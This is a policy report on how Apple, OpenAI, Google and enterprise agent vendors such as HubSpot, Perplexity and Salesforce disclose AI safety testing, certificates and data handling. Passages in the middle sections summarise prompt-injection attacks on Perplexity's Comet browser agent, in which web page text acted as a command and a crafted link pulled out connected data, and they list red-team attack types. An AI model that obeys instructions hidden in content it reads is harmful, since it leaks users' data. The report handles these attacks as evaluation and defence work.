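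Apple's documents specify the data OpenAI receives: the request and any attachments, along with the time zone, country, device type, language and the feature in use. Apple hides the user's IP address but passes on an approximate location. If the user has not signed in to a ChatGPT account, OpenAI must use the request only to answer it, must not train on it, and must not store it unless the law requires it to. If the user has signed in, OpenAI's own policies and the user's ChatGPT settings apply, and OpenAI may log the request and train on it. An employee of the accounting firm who is signed in to a personal account and asks ChatGPT through Siri to check a client's letter could therefore give OpenAI the client's figures to train on.

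Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* states that when Siri uses another company's service, that company's terms and privacy policy apply, so OpenAI's terms also govern ChatGPT's answers. Users can report a concern about the ChatGPT extension to Apple and decide separately whether to share it with OpenAI. A complaint about a harmful answer may therefore reach only Apple, which cannot retrain the model.

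The relevant safety document is OpenAI's system card for the model that answered, but Apple doesn't name the model in its privacy page or user guide. The model can also change without any change to the phone. In May 2025, OpenAI made GPT-4.1 mini its default, and Siri's ChatGPT requests switched to it automatically, according to MacRumors' *Siri on Your iPhone Just Got a ChatGPT Boost* (2025). Three months later, Apple confirmed that iOS 26 would use GPT-5, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 to Bring ChatGPT-5 Integration to Apple Intelligence* (2025). Apple does not appear to have named the model for iOS 27. People who connect an account can also use OpenAI's more powerful models, so two people with the same iPhone may need different system cards.

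OpenAI's *How your data is handled when you use ChatGPT through Apple's integrations* says the company processes requests from people without an account only to give "a safe response" and to comply with the law. OpenAI's filters presumably still check each request. But OpenAI doesn't store these requests or receive the IP address, and these privacy protections would make it hard to notice one person making a series of harmful requests that each look innocent.

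Apple may add more outside services. Bloomberg's *Apple to Let Users Choose Rival AI Models Across iOS 27 Features* (2026) reported in May that Apple planned to offer several companies' models for tasks such as writing and image editing. Each company would presumably have its own terms and safety documents.

### What Google contributed to Apple's own models

On 12 January 2026, Google and Apple announced a multi-year collaboration in which the next generation of Apple Foundation Models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" (Google, 2026). Apple had concluded that Google's technology was the most capable foundation available. The models would still run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for processing requests too demanding for a phone or laptop.

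Apple introduced five models on 8 June. In its technical overview, Apple describes all five as "custom-built in collaboration with Google" but never mentions Gemini. Its executives told journalists more the same day.

| Model | Where it runs | Main purpose | What Apple has said about Gemini's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | Apple devices | General text and image tasks | Apple refined it with Gemini's outputs |
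| AFM 3 Core Advanced | Apple's more powerful devices | Siri's new voices, dictation | The same |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Apple's servers | Most server requests | The same |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Apple's servers | Making and editing images | The same |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia chips in Google Cloud | Using tools, complex reasoning | Its quality is "similar to Gemini frontier models" |

Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI, said Apple trained the first four on proprietary data with reinforcement learning and then refined them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models", according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant*. He did not explain how Apple and Google made Cloud Pro. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said Apple uses none of the models that Google deploys to its customers. Cloud Pro could still be a Gemini model that Google adapted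 for Apple alone.

Press accounts differ on how closely Apple's models are related to Gemini. The Next Web described a custom Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while MacRumors concluded from Subramanya's account of the four smaller models that Apple had not adopted Gemini wholesale. The companies' statements don't resolve the difference. In January, they used the phrase "based on" Gemini, which suggests a closer relationship than learning from its outputs. In June, Apple added that all its models "shared a common initial foundation" before it specialised them, but did not identify that foundation.

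*Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026), an outside examination of Core Advanced, observed the model running on a Mac without opening its files. The one possible link to Google it found was the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a model reads and has the same vocabulary of 262,144 entries as Gemma 3, one of Google's open models. Apple might have started from a Google model, or it might have borrowed the vocabulary because sharing it makes it easier to train one model on another's outputs.

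Apple and Google have not disclosed which Gemini models supplied the outputs, how many Apple used, how large Cloud Pro is, or whether it began as a Gemini model. If it did, the EU's computing-power test would help determine which company legally counts as its developer. The companies also have not said whether Google gave Apple any unpublished safety results.

### Why Gemini's safety results do not carry over

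Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. The developer sends a large set of prompts to a "teacher" model and collects its answers. It then trains a "student" model to make those answers more likely. For a prompt *x* and a teacher's answer made of pieces *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training reduces the sum

−Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability the student gives to the next piece. In another version, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next piece. Apple has not said which kind of output it used. It does have experience with the technique, since it trained its 2025 on-device model partly by distillation from a larger model of its own.

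The student learns from the teacher's behaviour only on the prompts the developer chose. Suppose Gemini ignores hidden instructions in 98% of the emails that contain them, and Apple collects a million of its answers, 200 of them to such emails. The student's training data would then include about 196 good responses and four bad ones. How well the student resists hidden instructions depends on how it generalises from those 200 examples and on the rest of its training, so its rate could be well below 98%, or above it if Apple removed the bad responses and added its own training. If Apple chose prompts only about summaries and dictation, the student would have learned nothing directly from Gemini about refusing to help with a weapon.

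A model's size also affects its risks. Core Advanced has 20 billion parameters but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. A small student model can pick up its teacher's fluent style without all its knowledge. This probably makes the student less useful to someone planning a cyberattack, but it could also make it more likely to state falsehoods confidently.

Developers then change the student further. Apple, for example, compresses its models to fit its hardware. Apple (2025) reported that its compressed on-device model did about 4.6% worse than the original on a multilingual test of school mathematics, and 1.5% better on a broad test of knowledge. These changes were small, and Apple had already trained add-ons to recover lost quality. Still, compression that changes a model's math scores may also change which requests it refuses.

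Google's filters and account monitoring don't come with Gemini's outputs, so Apple has to supply its own safeguards and test them with its own models. Google's documents are still a good guide to what Apple should test. If Cloud Pro is similar in quality to Gemini's frontier models, it needs the same assessments for severe risks.

### What Apple has published about safety

Apple published an overview of its models in June 2025 and a technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models Tech Report 2025*, that July. These documents describe two language models. The 2026 overview covers five models but has a shorter account of safety.

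| Topic | Apple's 2025 overview | Apple's 2026 overview |
|---|---|---|
| Named risks | Hallucination, prompt injection, sensitive content, bias | Sensitive content, bias, misuse in general |
| Safety evaluations | Tests of the models and of every feature before release, with other companies' models for comparison | No description beyond red teaming |
| Red teaming | By people, across features, for risks particular to each region | By people, with native speakers, in all supported regions |
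| Languages | Safety training, filters and test data for several languages, with advice from language and cultural experts | Safety training for several languages, and filters for each language |
| Severe misuse, such as weapons or cyberattacks | No specific mention | No specific mention |
| Safety scores | None | None, only "significant progress" |

Apple's overview does not mention prompt injection, and that omission is hard to defend. In 2025, Apple acknowledged that its models were susceptible to it. According to Apple (2026), Siri AI can now search a user's messages and emails, read what is on the screen and act across apps. An attacker therefore has more places to leave instructions and more to gain if Siri follows them. Apple may well have tested for this, but its overview does not alert users to the risk.

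Apple does publish numbers on quality. Graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud on 64.7% of text prompts and the previous server model on 8.7%. Apple also reports that overall satisfaction with the responses rose by about 36% in relative terms, but it gives no starting score, so the rise could be from 50 to 68 or from 70 to 95. Graders also scored truthfulness, the measure closest to the accounting firm's worry about wrong figures, but Apple gives no separate result for it. In 2025, Apple compared its models with outside ones and admitted that its server model was behind GPT-4o. The 2026 overview has comparisons only with Apple's own models and systems.

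The June overview was a launch document for models still in beta, so some of these gaps could have been temporary. Apple promised a technical report with new evaluations "later this summer" but does not appear to have published one by early December. According to Simon, Core Advanced has no model card either. He wrote his own from measurements and Apple's scattered statements.

Apple does not mention a safety framework in its June announcement or its overview. Its four responsible AI principles are to give users useful tools, represent them fairly, design with care and protect privacy. Unlike the frameworks of Microsoft and the large model developers, these principles do not set a level of capability at which Apple would hold a model back. California's SB 53 could require Apple to publish a framework if training Cloud Pro took enough computing power, but Apple has not disclosed how much it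 used.

People outside Apple can observe some of the safeguards. Simon found a separate safety process on the Mac he examined, with two small models of 300 million parameters each. Judging by their names, one classifies requests and the other checks images. He also found a reference to a list of forbidden outputs in the system log. The two safety models are separate from the main model, so Apple can update them without changing it. Simon's measurements show that the safeguards exist and how much memory they use, but not how many harmful requests they catch.

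The lack of a model card also affects other companies. Apple lets app developers build on its on-device models, which makes Apple a model developer too. It gives them built-in filters, design guidance and rules on acceptable use. Simon reports that Apple's guide for developers also lists basic mathematics, code and logical reasoning as "capabilities to avoid", which is a clear and useful limit. But when Apple updates the model, app developers cannot keep using the older version or check a model card to see what changed.

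Apple gives ordinary users less information about risks. Its Usage Terms for Apple Intelligence cover usage limits, abuse and age restrictions, and make users responsible for following the law. The terms contain no warning that an answer may be wrong, though the software licence they supplement may have one.

### How Apple documents privacy

Apple's account of Private Cloud Compute is far more exact. The system has five requirements, which Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* reports are unchanged on Google's servers:

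- **Stateless computation:** the servers use personal data only to answer the request and then discard them.
- **Enforceable guarantees:** the technology enforces the rules, so users do not have to rely on a promise.
- **No privileged runtime access:** even the staff who run the servers cannot get around the protections.
- **Non-targetability:** an attacker cannot single out one person's data without attacking the whole system.
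- **Verifiable transparency:** outside researchers can check that the servers run the software Apple has published.

Apple also explains how it meets these requirements in Google Cloud. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), its engineers say they handle incoming network data in an isolated process, restart shared software often and keep cryptographic keys on a separate virtual machine. They also promise to publish all the programs that run in the Google Cloud deployment so that others can inspect them.

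*Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026) cites an Ernst & Young audit of how Apple sets up its Private Cloud Compute servers. The audit period, the year to 30 April 2026, ended more than a month before Apple announced its expansion to Google Cloud, so the audit may not apply there. In July, InfoQ (2026) reported that Apple planned to release an updated security guide later in the year and had not disclosed which Google Cloud regions it would use.

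These measures protect a request from Apple, Google and anyone who attacks their servers, but they do not ensure that the answer is correct. Even if every server worked as Apple promised, Siri could follow instructions hidden in a stranger's email and share a user's photos with the wrong person. Apple may have built in a confirmation step to prevent this, but its overview does not describe one.

The privacy design also makes mistakes harder to study, because Private Cloud Compute keeps no requests. Apple cannot search old conversations for cases in which Siri confused two people, so it has to rely on user feedback and on tests with invented or volunteered data. This is a reasonable tradeoff for privacy, but it makes the results of pre-release tests more important.

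### Apple's case for its approach

Apple argues that an assistant with access to someone's messages, photos and email must put protecting them first, and that people should be able to verify this protection without trusting the company. The argument is reasonable because a single flaw in the servers could expose many people's private data, while most of Siri's wrong answers will be a minor nuisance. Privacy guarantees are also easier to check than behaviour, because an engineer can inspect a server's software but can only estimate how often a model makes things up.

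Apple could also argue that it needs model cards less than OpenAI or Anthropic does. It controls the devices, the operating systems, the filters and most of the features, so it can test a finished product without passing information to another company. Its System Orchestrator software decides which model gets each request. Many of its features do narrow jobs such as dictation, where mistakes are easy to see. Apple is also releasing Siri AI gradually, as a beta in English, and at first it won't be available in China or on iPhones and iPads in the EU. But Apple says it is leaving out those places because of regulation or privacy and security, not because it doubts the models.

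This defence works better for dictation than for Siri AI, which Apple advertises as able to answer questions on "virtually any topic". It also doesn't cover developers who build apps on Apple's models. Apple's control over the whole product makes it easier to publish test results, because Apple knows the model, instructions and filters and needs few of these details from a supplier. Microsoft's Copilot cards at least give the accounting firm a list of tests to work from. If its staff wanted to use Siri AI with clients' emails, the firm would have to write most of that list itself.

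## What enterprise software and agent vendors disclose

Apple and Microsoft train their own models, but most companies that sell AI agents do not. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what the makers of 30 widely used agents had made public by 31 December 2025. It came out in February 2026 and is the broadest survey available. The makers had published plenty of information on what their agents can do, but much less on whether anyone had tested them for safety.

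### What the AI Agent Index found

The researchers started with 95 candidates. To qualify, an agent had to be able to use tools at least three times in a row on its own, change things as well as talk about them, and handle more than one narrow type of work. The agent or its maker also had to be prominent, for example because investors valued the company at $1 billion or more. The final list had 12 chat assistants with tools; 5 agents that operate a browser, phone or computer; and 13 enterprise platforms, where organisations set up agents for work such as customer support.

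The team filled in 45 fields for each agent, from its price to its defences against misuse. Eight fields were about safety: guardrails, isolation from other systems, the risks the maker had evaluated, the results, outside testing, benchmark scores, arrangements for reporting flaws, and known incidents. Only information about the agent itself counted, so if a company offered only the model developer's tests, the researchers treated that as no information.

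| Type of agent | Agents | Safety fields with no public information | Average per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise platforms | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) | 5.3 of 8 |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) | 4.8 of 8 |
| Chat assistants | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) | 3.5 of 8 |
| All | 30 | 135 of 240 (56%) | 4.5 of 8 |

In the other 37 fields, information was missing in 92 of 1,110 cases, or about 8%. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and they found outside testing for only three: Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. But they found compliance standards, such as security certificates, on record for all but five agents.

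Four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made all four, so no product built on a licensed model had one. Four is a generous count, because for Claude Code the researchers cite a section on agent misuse in the card for Opus 4.5, one of the models it runs on. Elsewhere in the paper, they credit only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use with a dedicated card.

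Model developers have an advantage here. OpenAI controls ChatGPT Agent's model, the software around it and the virtual computer on which the agent works, so it could test them together. It evaluated the agent for jailbreaks, hallucinations, fairness, cyber abilities and help with weapons, among other things. But this control can't fully explain how much a company discloses, because OpenAI also sells AgentKit, a platform for building agents, which Staufer and colleagues include among the platforms that generally offer optional guardrails and little information on built-in ones. A company apparently documents less when its customers design the agent, even if it trained the model itself.

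The figures have limits, because a company may have tested its agent and kept the results to itself or shared them only with customers who signed a confidentiality agreement. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes developers as "withholding evidence" of their safety practices, which assumes that the evidence exists. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% replied, and four made substantive comments. Few companies therefore disputed the gaps, but those that didn't reply may not have read the email.

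The field for known incidents also distorts the count slightly. Manus, a Chinese-founded agent company, had public information in only one of the eight safety fields. That field was presumably the one for incidents, since the researchers list Manus among the agents with reported security problems. An agent with no known problems would have scored worse on that field without being less transparent.

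The Index also covers only large, general-purpose products at one point in time. It leaves out specialised ones such as GitHub Copilot, and Microsoft's new application cards appeared after its cut-off date. An earlier edition covered 67 systems, and only five of their developers provided safety evaluations, according to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Develop an AI Agent Index to Inform Governance of Agentic Systems*. The share is higher in the current edition, at five of 30, but the earlier edition had broader criteria and included agents from university research groups, so the two figures don't show a trend.

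### HubSpot and Perplexity

Two of the Index's case studies show that a company can publish a lot about its product and still leave customers unsure how the product will behave.

HubSpot sells software for marketing, sales and customer service. Its customers create Breeze agents by filling in templates, without programming. Staufer and colleagues rate autonomy from level 1, where the user directs everything, to level 5, where the user can only watch. They place Breeze at levels 1 to 3 while a customer is designing an agent, and at level 5 once the agent is running and starts work by itself, for example when a customer record changes. HubSpot requires human approval of actions by default, but agents with automatic triggers can run without it. The researchers found no documented way to stop an agent partway through a task.

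HubSpot's public evidence of safety is mostly about compliance. It lists SOC 2 (an audit of security controls) and compliance with European and American privacy laws. HubSpot says it protects the model with PurpleLlama, a set of safety tools from Meta, and that the security firm PacketLabs tried to break into the system, but it does not publish the method or results of that test. Its trust site has a page headed "Model Card" for Breeze, but Staufer and colleagues found few details there on safety features or red teaming. Breeze supports only OpenAI's models and selects one automatically, so customers can find out whose models they are using.

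HubSpot's position has some merit. Breeze works mostly inside the customer's own databases and tools, which limits the harm it can do to outsiders. The customer also writes part of each agent. Staufer and colleagues call the result a joint product, in which HubSpot cannot anticipate every use and the customer cannot inspect the model.

Comet is a finished browser with a built-in agent, and Perplexity decides how that agent behaves, so the company cannot make the same argument. The agent operates at autonomy levels 4 and 5, the highest in the Index, and users cannot easily step in once it has started a task. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet, no outside testing and no benchmark scores. Perplexity had published research on defending browser agents against prompt injection, but no safety results for Comet itself.

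In 2025, security researchers demonstrated attacks on Perplexity's Comet browser. In one, Comet could treat text on a malicious web page as a command. In another, a specially written link could extract data from services the user had connected. Anthropic published success rates for attacks on its own browser agent that August. Similar results for Comet would have been useful, and Perplexity could have published them.

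The websites that Comet visits also have an interest in disclosure. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent while shopping. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for its user works "just like a human assistant" and need not follow the rules that websites set for automated visitors. For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with AI. Enterprise platforms generally leave this to the customer, so if the accounting firm set up an agent to answer clients' emails, the firm would probably be responsible for telling them.

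### What certificate holders have shown

HubSpot's approach is common in business software, where buyers have long used certificates to check a supplier's security. A certificate is evidence because an outsider has examined the company, but the outsider has usually examined its procedures, not the agent's behavior, which is what the accounting firm wants to know about.

For a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines a company's controls, such as limits on who can access customer data and procedures for responding to a security breach. Security is the only required subject. The company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", which covers whether a system processes data completely and accurately. Even for processing integrity, the accountant tests the controls that the company has described. If one control is that staff review complaints about wrong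 outputs every week, the accountant would check that the reviews took place but would not measure how many outputs were wrong.

ISO 42001 is more relevant. It is an international standard for what Salesforce's *Trusted AI Resources* calls an AI management system, a structure for establishing, maintaining and improving responsible AI practices. A certified company has shown an auditor that it has an AI policy, assesses risks and effects on people, assigns responsibilities and follows up on problems. The standard does not set a maximum error rate. A vendor that found its agent put one client's details into another's letter once in every 1,000 drafts could still be certified if it judged this rate acceptable, recorded its reasons and arranged to check again in six months.

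| Evidence | What an outsider has examined | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | The design of the company's controls, on one date | Whether the controls work in practice |
| SOC 2 Type II | Whether the controls worked over a period, often 6 to 12 months | How the agent behaves when every control is working |
| ISO 27001 | How the company manages information security | The same |
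| ISO 42001 | How the company manages AI and its risks | The size of the risks it has accepted |
| Penetration test | Whether hired attackers could break in | The result, unless the company publishes it, and ordinary mistakes |

Staufer and colleagues do not count general compliance audits as outside testing of an agent, and two entries in their AI Agent Index suggest they are right. A buyer could hardly tell Claude Code from Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents, by certificates alone, but the safety information found for each differs widely. For Claude Code, the Index lists SOC 2, ISO 27001, ISO 42001 and FedRAMP High, an approval for handling sensitive US government data. Claude Code is also the only agent for which Staufer and colleagues found information in all eight safety fields. For Agentforce, they list most of the same certificates, and Salesforce has since added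 ISO 42001. But they found nothing on the risks Salesforce had evaluated, the results or any outside testing.

Certificates are still useful. Data theft is a serious risk with any agent that reads client files, and SOC 2 is decent evidence that a vendor is not careless about security. A vendor cannot get an ISO 42001 certificate without written risk assessments, so the accounting firm can ask to see the assessment for the product it is buying.

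### Salesforce

Salesforce, which mainly sells software for keeping track of customers, publishes more than most vendors, so it is a fair test of how much a customer can learn. Suppose the accounting firm used Agentforce to answer clients' questions about their accounts.

A firm using Agentforce could find out that it might be relying on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. To read about the limits of Claude or GPT, it would have to look up the developer's own model card, as Copilot customers do, because Salesforce provides model cards only for models it owns.

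Salesforce also divides its material into two groups with different legal weight. The first counts as "Documentation" under the customer's main agreement and consists of the ISO 42001 certification, the model cards and a set of help pages, several of which explain tools for testing and monitoring agents. The second is only informational and includes Salesforce's accounts of ethics reviews and its benchmark. If a customer's contract promises that the service will match its documentation, as OpenAI's contract does, that promise may not cover statements in the second group.

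Salesforce's annual *Trusted AI and Agents Impact Report* (2025) lists four risks that agents bring: misuse by users, unintended harmful actions, loss of human control, and automation bias, which is people's habit of trusting a machine's output without checking it. Salesforce addresses these risks with what it calls trust patterns, such as "mindful friction", a deliberate pause in which a person must review an important action.

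In the same report, Salesforce lists data masking among the safeguards that protect sensitive information when people use agents. Masking replaces details such as names with placeholders before the text goes to the model. According to a footnote, Salesforce disables masking for agents, although it is available for simpler features such as suggested replies. An agent that has to look up a client's account probably needs the client's name, so there may be a good reason for this. But the footnote deserves more prominence, because a reader who skips it would think agents have a protection they lack.

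The second report came out in May 2026. Salesforce's summary of it, *Trust in the Era of Agents*, says that the company reviewed more than 370 internal uses of AI and more than 240 AI capabilities for customers in its 2026 financial year. Salesforce's *FY26 Stakeholder Impact Report* cites "over 600 trusted AI reviews on Salesforce AI products and features". If these are the same reviews, about six in ten concerned AI that Salesforce uses itself, so the larger number overstates how much checking the products received. Like Microsoft's count of its internal reviews, it also doesn't show customers what the reviewers found.

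Salesforce's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) includes a few test results. The company counts 19 internal and 2 external red teaming exercises up to September 2024. It reports that testing before launch reduced toxic, biased or unsafe outputs by 35% in an AI marketing feature, and that it worked with a partner to cut biased outputs in generated content from 69% to 4%.

The second result is more informative because it includes a starting rate. Salesforce doesn't say how many outputs it tested for either result or what it counted as biased. The starting rate of 69% suggests that the testers were trying to provoke bias, so 4% is probably not the rate in ordinary use. Neither result is about Agentforce, which launched in the last month covered by the count of exercises.

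Salesforce says the attacks its security staff try on Agentforce include manipulating the agent's goals and instructions, planting false information in its sources, and exploiting problems with its memory and context. The last is closest to the accounting firm's concern, since an agent that confuses the context of two conversations could give one client another's figures. Salesforce also generates random variations on attacks that have already worked, and has asked employees to play invented customers and look for subtler bias. This is a sensible programme, but Salesforce's description of it includes no success rates.

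Salesforce also publishes a benchmark that uses real customer data to score models and agents on sales and service tasks. It covers accuracy, cost, speed, and trust and safety. Few deployers offer anything comparable, and a customer could use it to choose a model for Agentforce. But the customer's agent would have its own instructions and data, which the benchmark does not test. Staufer and colleagues also found no benchmark results for Agentforce itself.

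Customers receive the rules on use more reliably than the test results. Salesforce wrote its AI acceptable use policy partly to match its model suppliers' policies. Under that policy, customers must tell people when they are dealing with an AI feature, and may not use AI to give individual medical, legal or financial advice directly to the public unless a qualified professional has reviewed and approved the advice. The restriction on advice is close to Anthropic's rule on professional review, so even a customer that had never read Anthropic's terms would have to follow a similar requirement.

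### ServiceNow and the reports to the OECD

Less information is available on some of Salesforce's competitors, such as ServiceNow, whose software companies use to handle requests to their IT and other departments. The AI Agent Index reports that ServiceNow customers can decide who may use an agent and which data it can access. The Index could not determine which guardrails run in the background, and found no information on the risks evaluated, safety results or outside testing. ServiceNow's agents are among the eight in the Index with known incidents or reported security concerns.

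Vendors can explain their practices through the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Since 2025, it has published companies' answers to a standard set of questions about how they follow a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of large economies started in 2023 under Japan's presidency. Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025) analysed the first 20 reports in *How are AI developers managing risks?*

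The original version was for developers of advanced AI and fit some companies better than others. The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 on 28 May, with different questions for model developers, companies that build applications, and organisations that use them. This could help with products on licensed models, because a company such as HubSpot can now answer as an application developer without having to discuss training it never did.

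Participation is voluntary, and more than 50 organisations promised to report under the new version. By the end of November 2026, the OECD had published 35 reports, including new ones from Microsoft, Salesforce, OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon also promised to report, but the latest report under its name dates from October 2025. SAP, ServiceNow and Workday, three of the largest suppliers of business software, do not appear in the list by name.

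The reports are limited as evidence because the OECD does not review or verify them before publication and tells companies to leave out anything confidential, which for many of them would include test results. The questions are also mainly about a company's practices rather than its individual products. A customer can learn how Salesforce or Microsoft tests its products in general, but a company files the same type of report whether it has one AI product or 50.

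Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) explains the company's automated testing more clearly than its Copilot cards do. One AI model plays a hostile user, and another judges each conversation. Microsoft compares these judgements with human ones, adjusts the judging model's instructions accordingly, and calculates rates for each risk.

Microsoft therefore had such rates, at least for the products it tested this way. It also planned more detailed measures that would "provide transparency through safety scorecards", but did not say who would see the scorecards. The application card it published for Microsoft 365 Copilot ten months later had no scores.

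### Why vendors publish so little

Salesforce and Microsoft both argue that figures can mislead. Salesforce points out that a toxicity score doesn't show how often a model produces toxic text or how bad that text is, and that a model may do well on a public test because it saw the questions in training. Microsoft describes the science of evaluating generative AI as young and warns that many widely used benchmarks translate poorly to real settings. These criticisms are fair for abstract scores but apply much less to a plain count, such as 12 letters containing another client's figures out of 10,000 drafts, provided the vendor describes the drafts. The accounting firm would learn from that count how often the problem occurred, and from a few examples how serious it was.

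In *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, a July 2026 guest post for the OECD, Paula Goldman of Salesforce writes that differing national rules force a multinational customer to prepare separate compliance documents for each jurisdiction, even when the agent and its safeguards are the same everywhere. She wants a shared framework that moves companies from "trust me" to "show me". Duplicate paperwork surely takes time that staff could spend on better documents. But her own example weakens this as a reason for not disclosing, since an identical agent's error rate would need only one document.

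The best reason for vendors not to publish test results is that customers change the product. An enterprise agent depends on the customer's instructions, data and permissions, and often on the customer's choice of model, which nine of the 13 enterprise platforms in the Index allow. A rate that Salesforce measured on its own test company might be too low for one customer and too high for another, and a customer that relied on it might skip its own tests.

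Vendors could still test the standard version. HubSpot's customers start from templates, so HubSpot could publish results for each template as supplied. A vendor with ten templates and six supported models would have 60 combinations to test. To show with 95% confidence that a fault occurs in fewer than about one in 1,000 tasks, it would need about 3,000 failure-free attempts per combination, or 180,000 in all. At five cents per attempt, a full round would cost $9,000. The real cost would be higher, because people have to write realistic tasks and check the automated judge, and the vendor would have to repeat the work when a model changed. A small start-up might struggle to afford that, but cost is not a convincing objection for companies the size of Salesforce or ServiceNow.

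A vendor also takes a commercial risk by publishing first. If Salesforce published a rate of 12 in 10,000 and ServiceNow published nothing, some buyers would conclude that Salesforce's product was worse. Goldman expects public reports to start a "race to the top", which could happen if large buyers began to treat the lack of a report as a bad sign. At present, it is easier for them to ask for a certificate, which most vendors have.

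Until that changes, customers have to do much of the testing themselves. Salesforce supplies a Testing Center for Agentforce, and the accounting firm could use it to test its agent with two invented clients who have similar names and different figures. The firm would learn something about its own agent but would probably miss rare faults. Salesforce is better placed to find those and could warn every customer about them.

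## What customers, regulators and outside testers found when they checked

Customers who have to test a product themselves may also have to document their conclusions. Under European and UK data protection law, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, called the controller, must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any use that is likely to put people at high risk. The assessment describes the processing, explains why it is necessary, and sets out the risks to people and the measures against them. When the accounting firm uses Copilot on clients' letters, the firm is normally the controller and Microsoft is its processor, so any assessment is the responsibility of the firm, which cannot inspect the product's model or filters.

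### What Microsoft fills in for its customers

In 2025, Microsoft released two assessment templates for Copilot, one for public bodies and one for businesses. The version for public bodies, *Build Your Own Data Protection Impact Assessment*, is adapted from a sample by Ireland's data protection regulator. It explains many of the questions and offers sample answers that the customer can edit. Microsoft also drafted the customer's reason for buying Copilot, which is that a government organisation wants to give its civil servants a digital assistant to increase efficiency.

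Microsoft warns that the template gives only baseline information. Customers must add their own details, risks, safeguards and approvals, because the assessment covers their own use of Copilot. For the accounting firm, the work would divide roughly as follows.

| Question | Who can answer it | What the firm could write |
|---|---|---|
| What will staff use Copilot for? | The firm | Drafting replies to clients, for example |
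| Which files can Copilot reach? | The firm, after checking its permissions | A list of folders and who can open them |
| How does Copilot process a prompt? | Microsoft | Microsoft's description |
| Which other companies handle the data? | Microsoft | The current list of subprocessors |
| How often does Copilot get a fact about a person wrong? | Microsoft in general, the firm for its own letters | No figure, unless Microsoft shares one or the firm runs tests |
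| How often do hidden instructions succeed? | Microsoft | No figure, unless Microsoft shares one |

A firm could complete every other part of the form carefully and still have to guess the last two answers.

The template also lists changes that should prompt a review, such as new features, new integrations, extra licences and expansion into other regions. A change of model is not among the examples, which is consistent with Microsoft's advice that a new model does not call for a new assessment. But an assessment from 2025 would probably need a review anyway, because Anthropic and OpenAI have since joined the list of subprocessors.

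### The UK regulator's assessment of its own Copilot

Yacomine's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)*, a draft from August to October 2024, covers a Copilot pilot with about 30 staff at the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK. The ICO's *IC-402341-B9H2* (2025), an entry in its log of information requests, records that somebody asked for the assessment in August 2025 and that the ICO withheld part of the information. The risk table is blank in the copy of the draft on a law firm's website, so outsiders cannot see which risks the ICO listed.

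Much of the rest came from Microsoft. The draft's assurance that prompts, retrieved data and responses stay within the Microsoft 365 "service boundary" closely follows the wording of Microsoft's privacy page at the time. Yacomine quoted Microsoft's terms on transfers abroad, which allow the company to send data to the United States or any other country where it or its subprocessors operate. The draft also repeats Microsoft's claim that Microsoft 365 has protections against prompt injection, but gives no evidence of how well they work.

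The ICO data protection officer's team, which reviews such drafts, found no real explanation of why the ICO needed Copilot. The section meant to explain this mostly described how Microsoft limits its use of data. The project team then added to the draft that automation would free colleagues for more valuable work. The reviewers also wanted more detail on what staff would use Copilot for. The project team accepted the recommendation but replied that Microsoft changes Copilot so often that any list would soon be out of date. Copilot's features do change often, but an employer can still list the uses it permits and add to them later.

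The problem is clearest with accuracy. The form has a question on whether the personal data are accurate. The draft answer is yes, because the people who look after the ICO's files are responsible for keeping them correct. This covers the data that go into Copilot but not its output. The reviewers objected that the answer rested on an assumption and did not justify the expected risk score of 6, which the ICO counts as medium. The project team responded by pointing to Copilot's on-screen warning to check for accuracy, its citations and future staff training. These are reasonable precautions, but they don't measure how often Copilot is wrong.

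The ICO calculates a risk score by multiplying impact by probability, each scored from 1 to 5. Suppose the 30 users each produce ten texts a day with Copilot over 220 working days, or 66,000 texts a year. If one text in 10,000 contains an uncaught, harmful mistake about a person, that is about seven mistakes a year. Something that happens several times a year scores 3 for probability. At one in 1,000, there are 66 mistakes a year, more than one a week, and probability scores 5. With an impact of 3, the risk score rises from 9, which the ICO can sometimes accept, to 15, which it should not. The ICO's own guidance would then have required the project team to consult the ICO as the regulator.

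The security answers were also incomplete. According to the draft, the cyber security team had not yet assessed the plans, and the reviewers called such an assessment vital. The project team had since found a consultant to do it and listed it as something to finish before processing began. But the pilot was scheduled to run from July to October, and the first draft is dated 22 August. These dates do not prove that the ICO started too early, because the pilot may have been delayed. The draft is also unsigned, and the ICO may have fixed these problems in a later version. It does show that even a regulator with specialist reviewers had to rely on Microsoft for its account of the product and had no measured error rate to put in the form.

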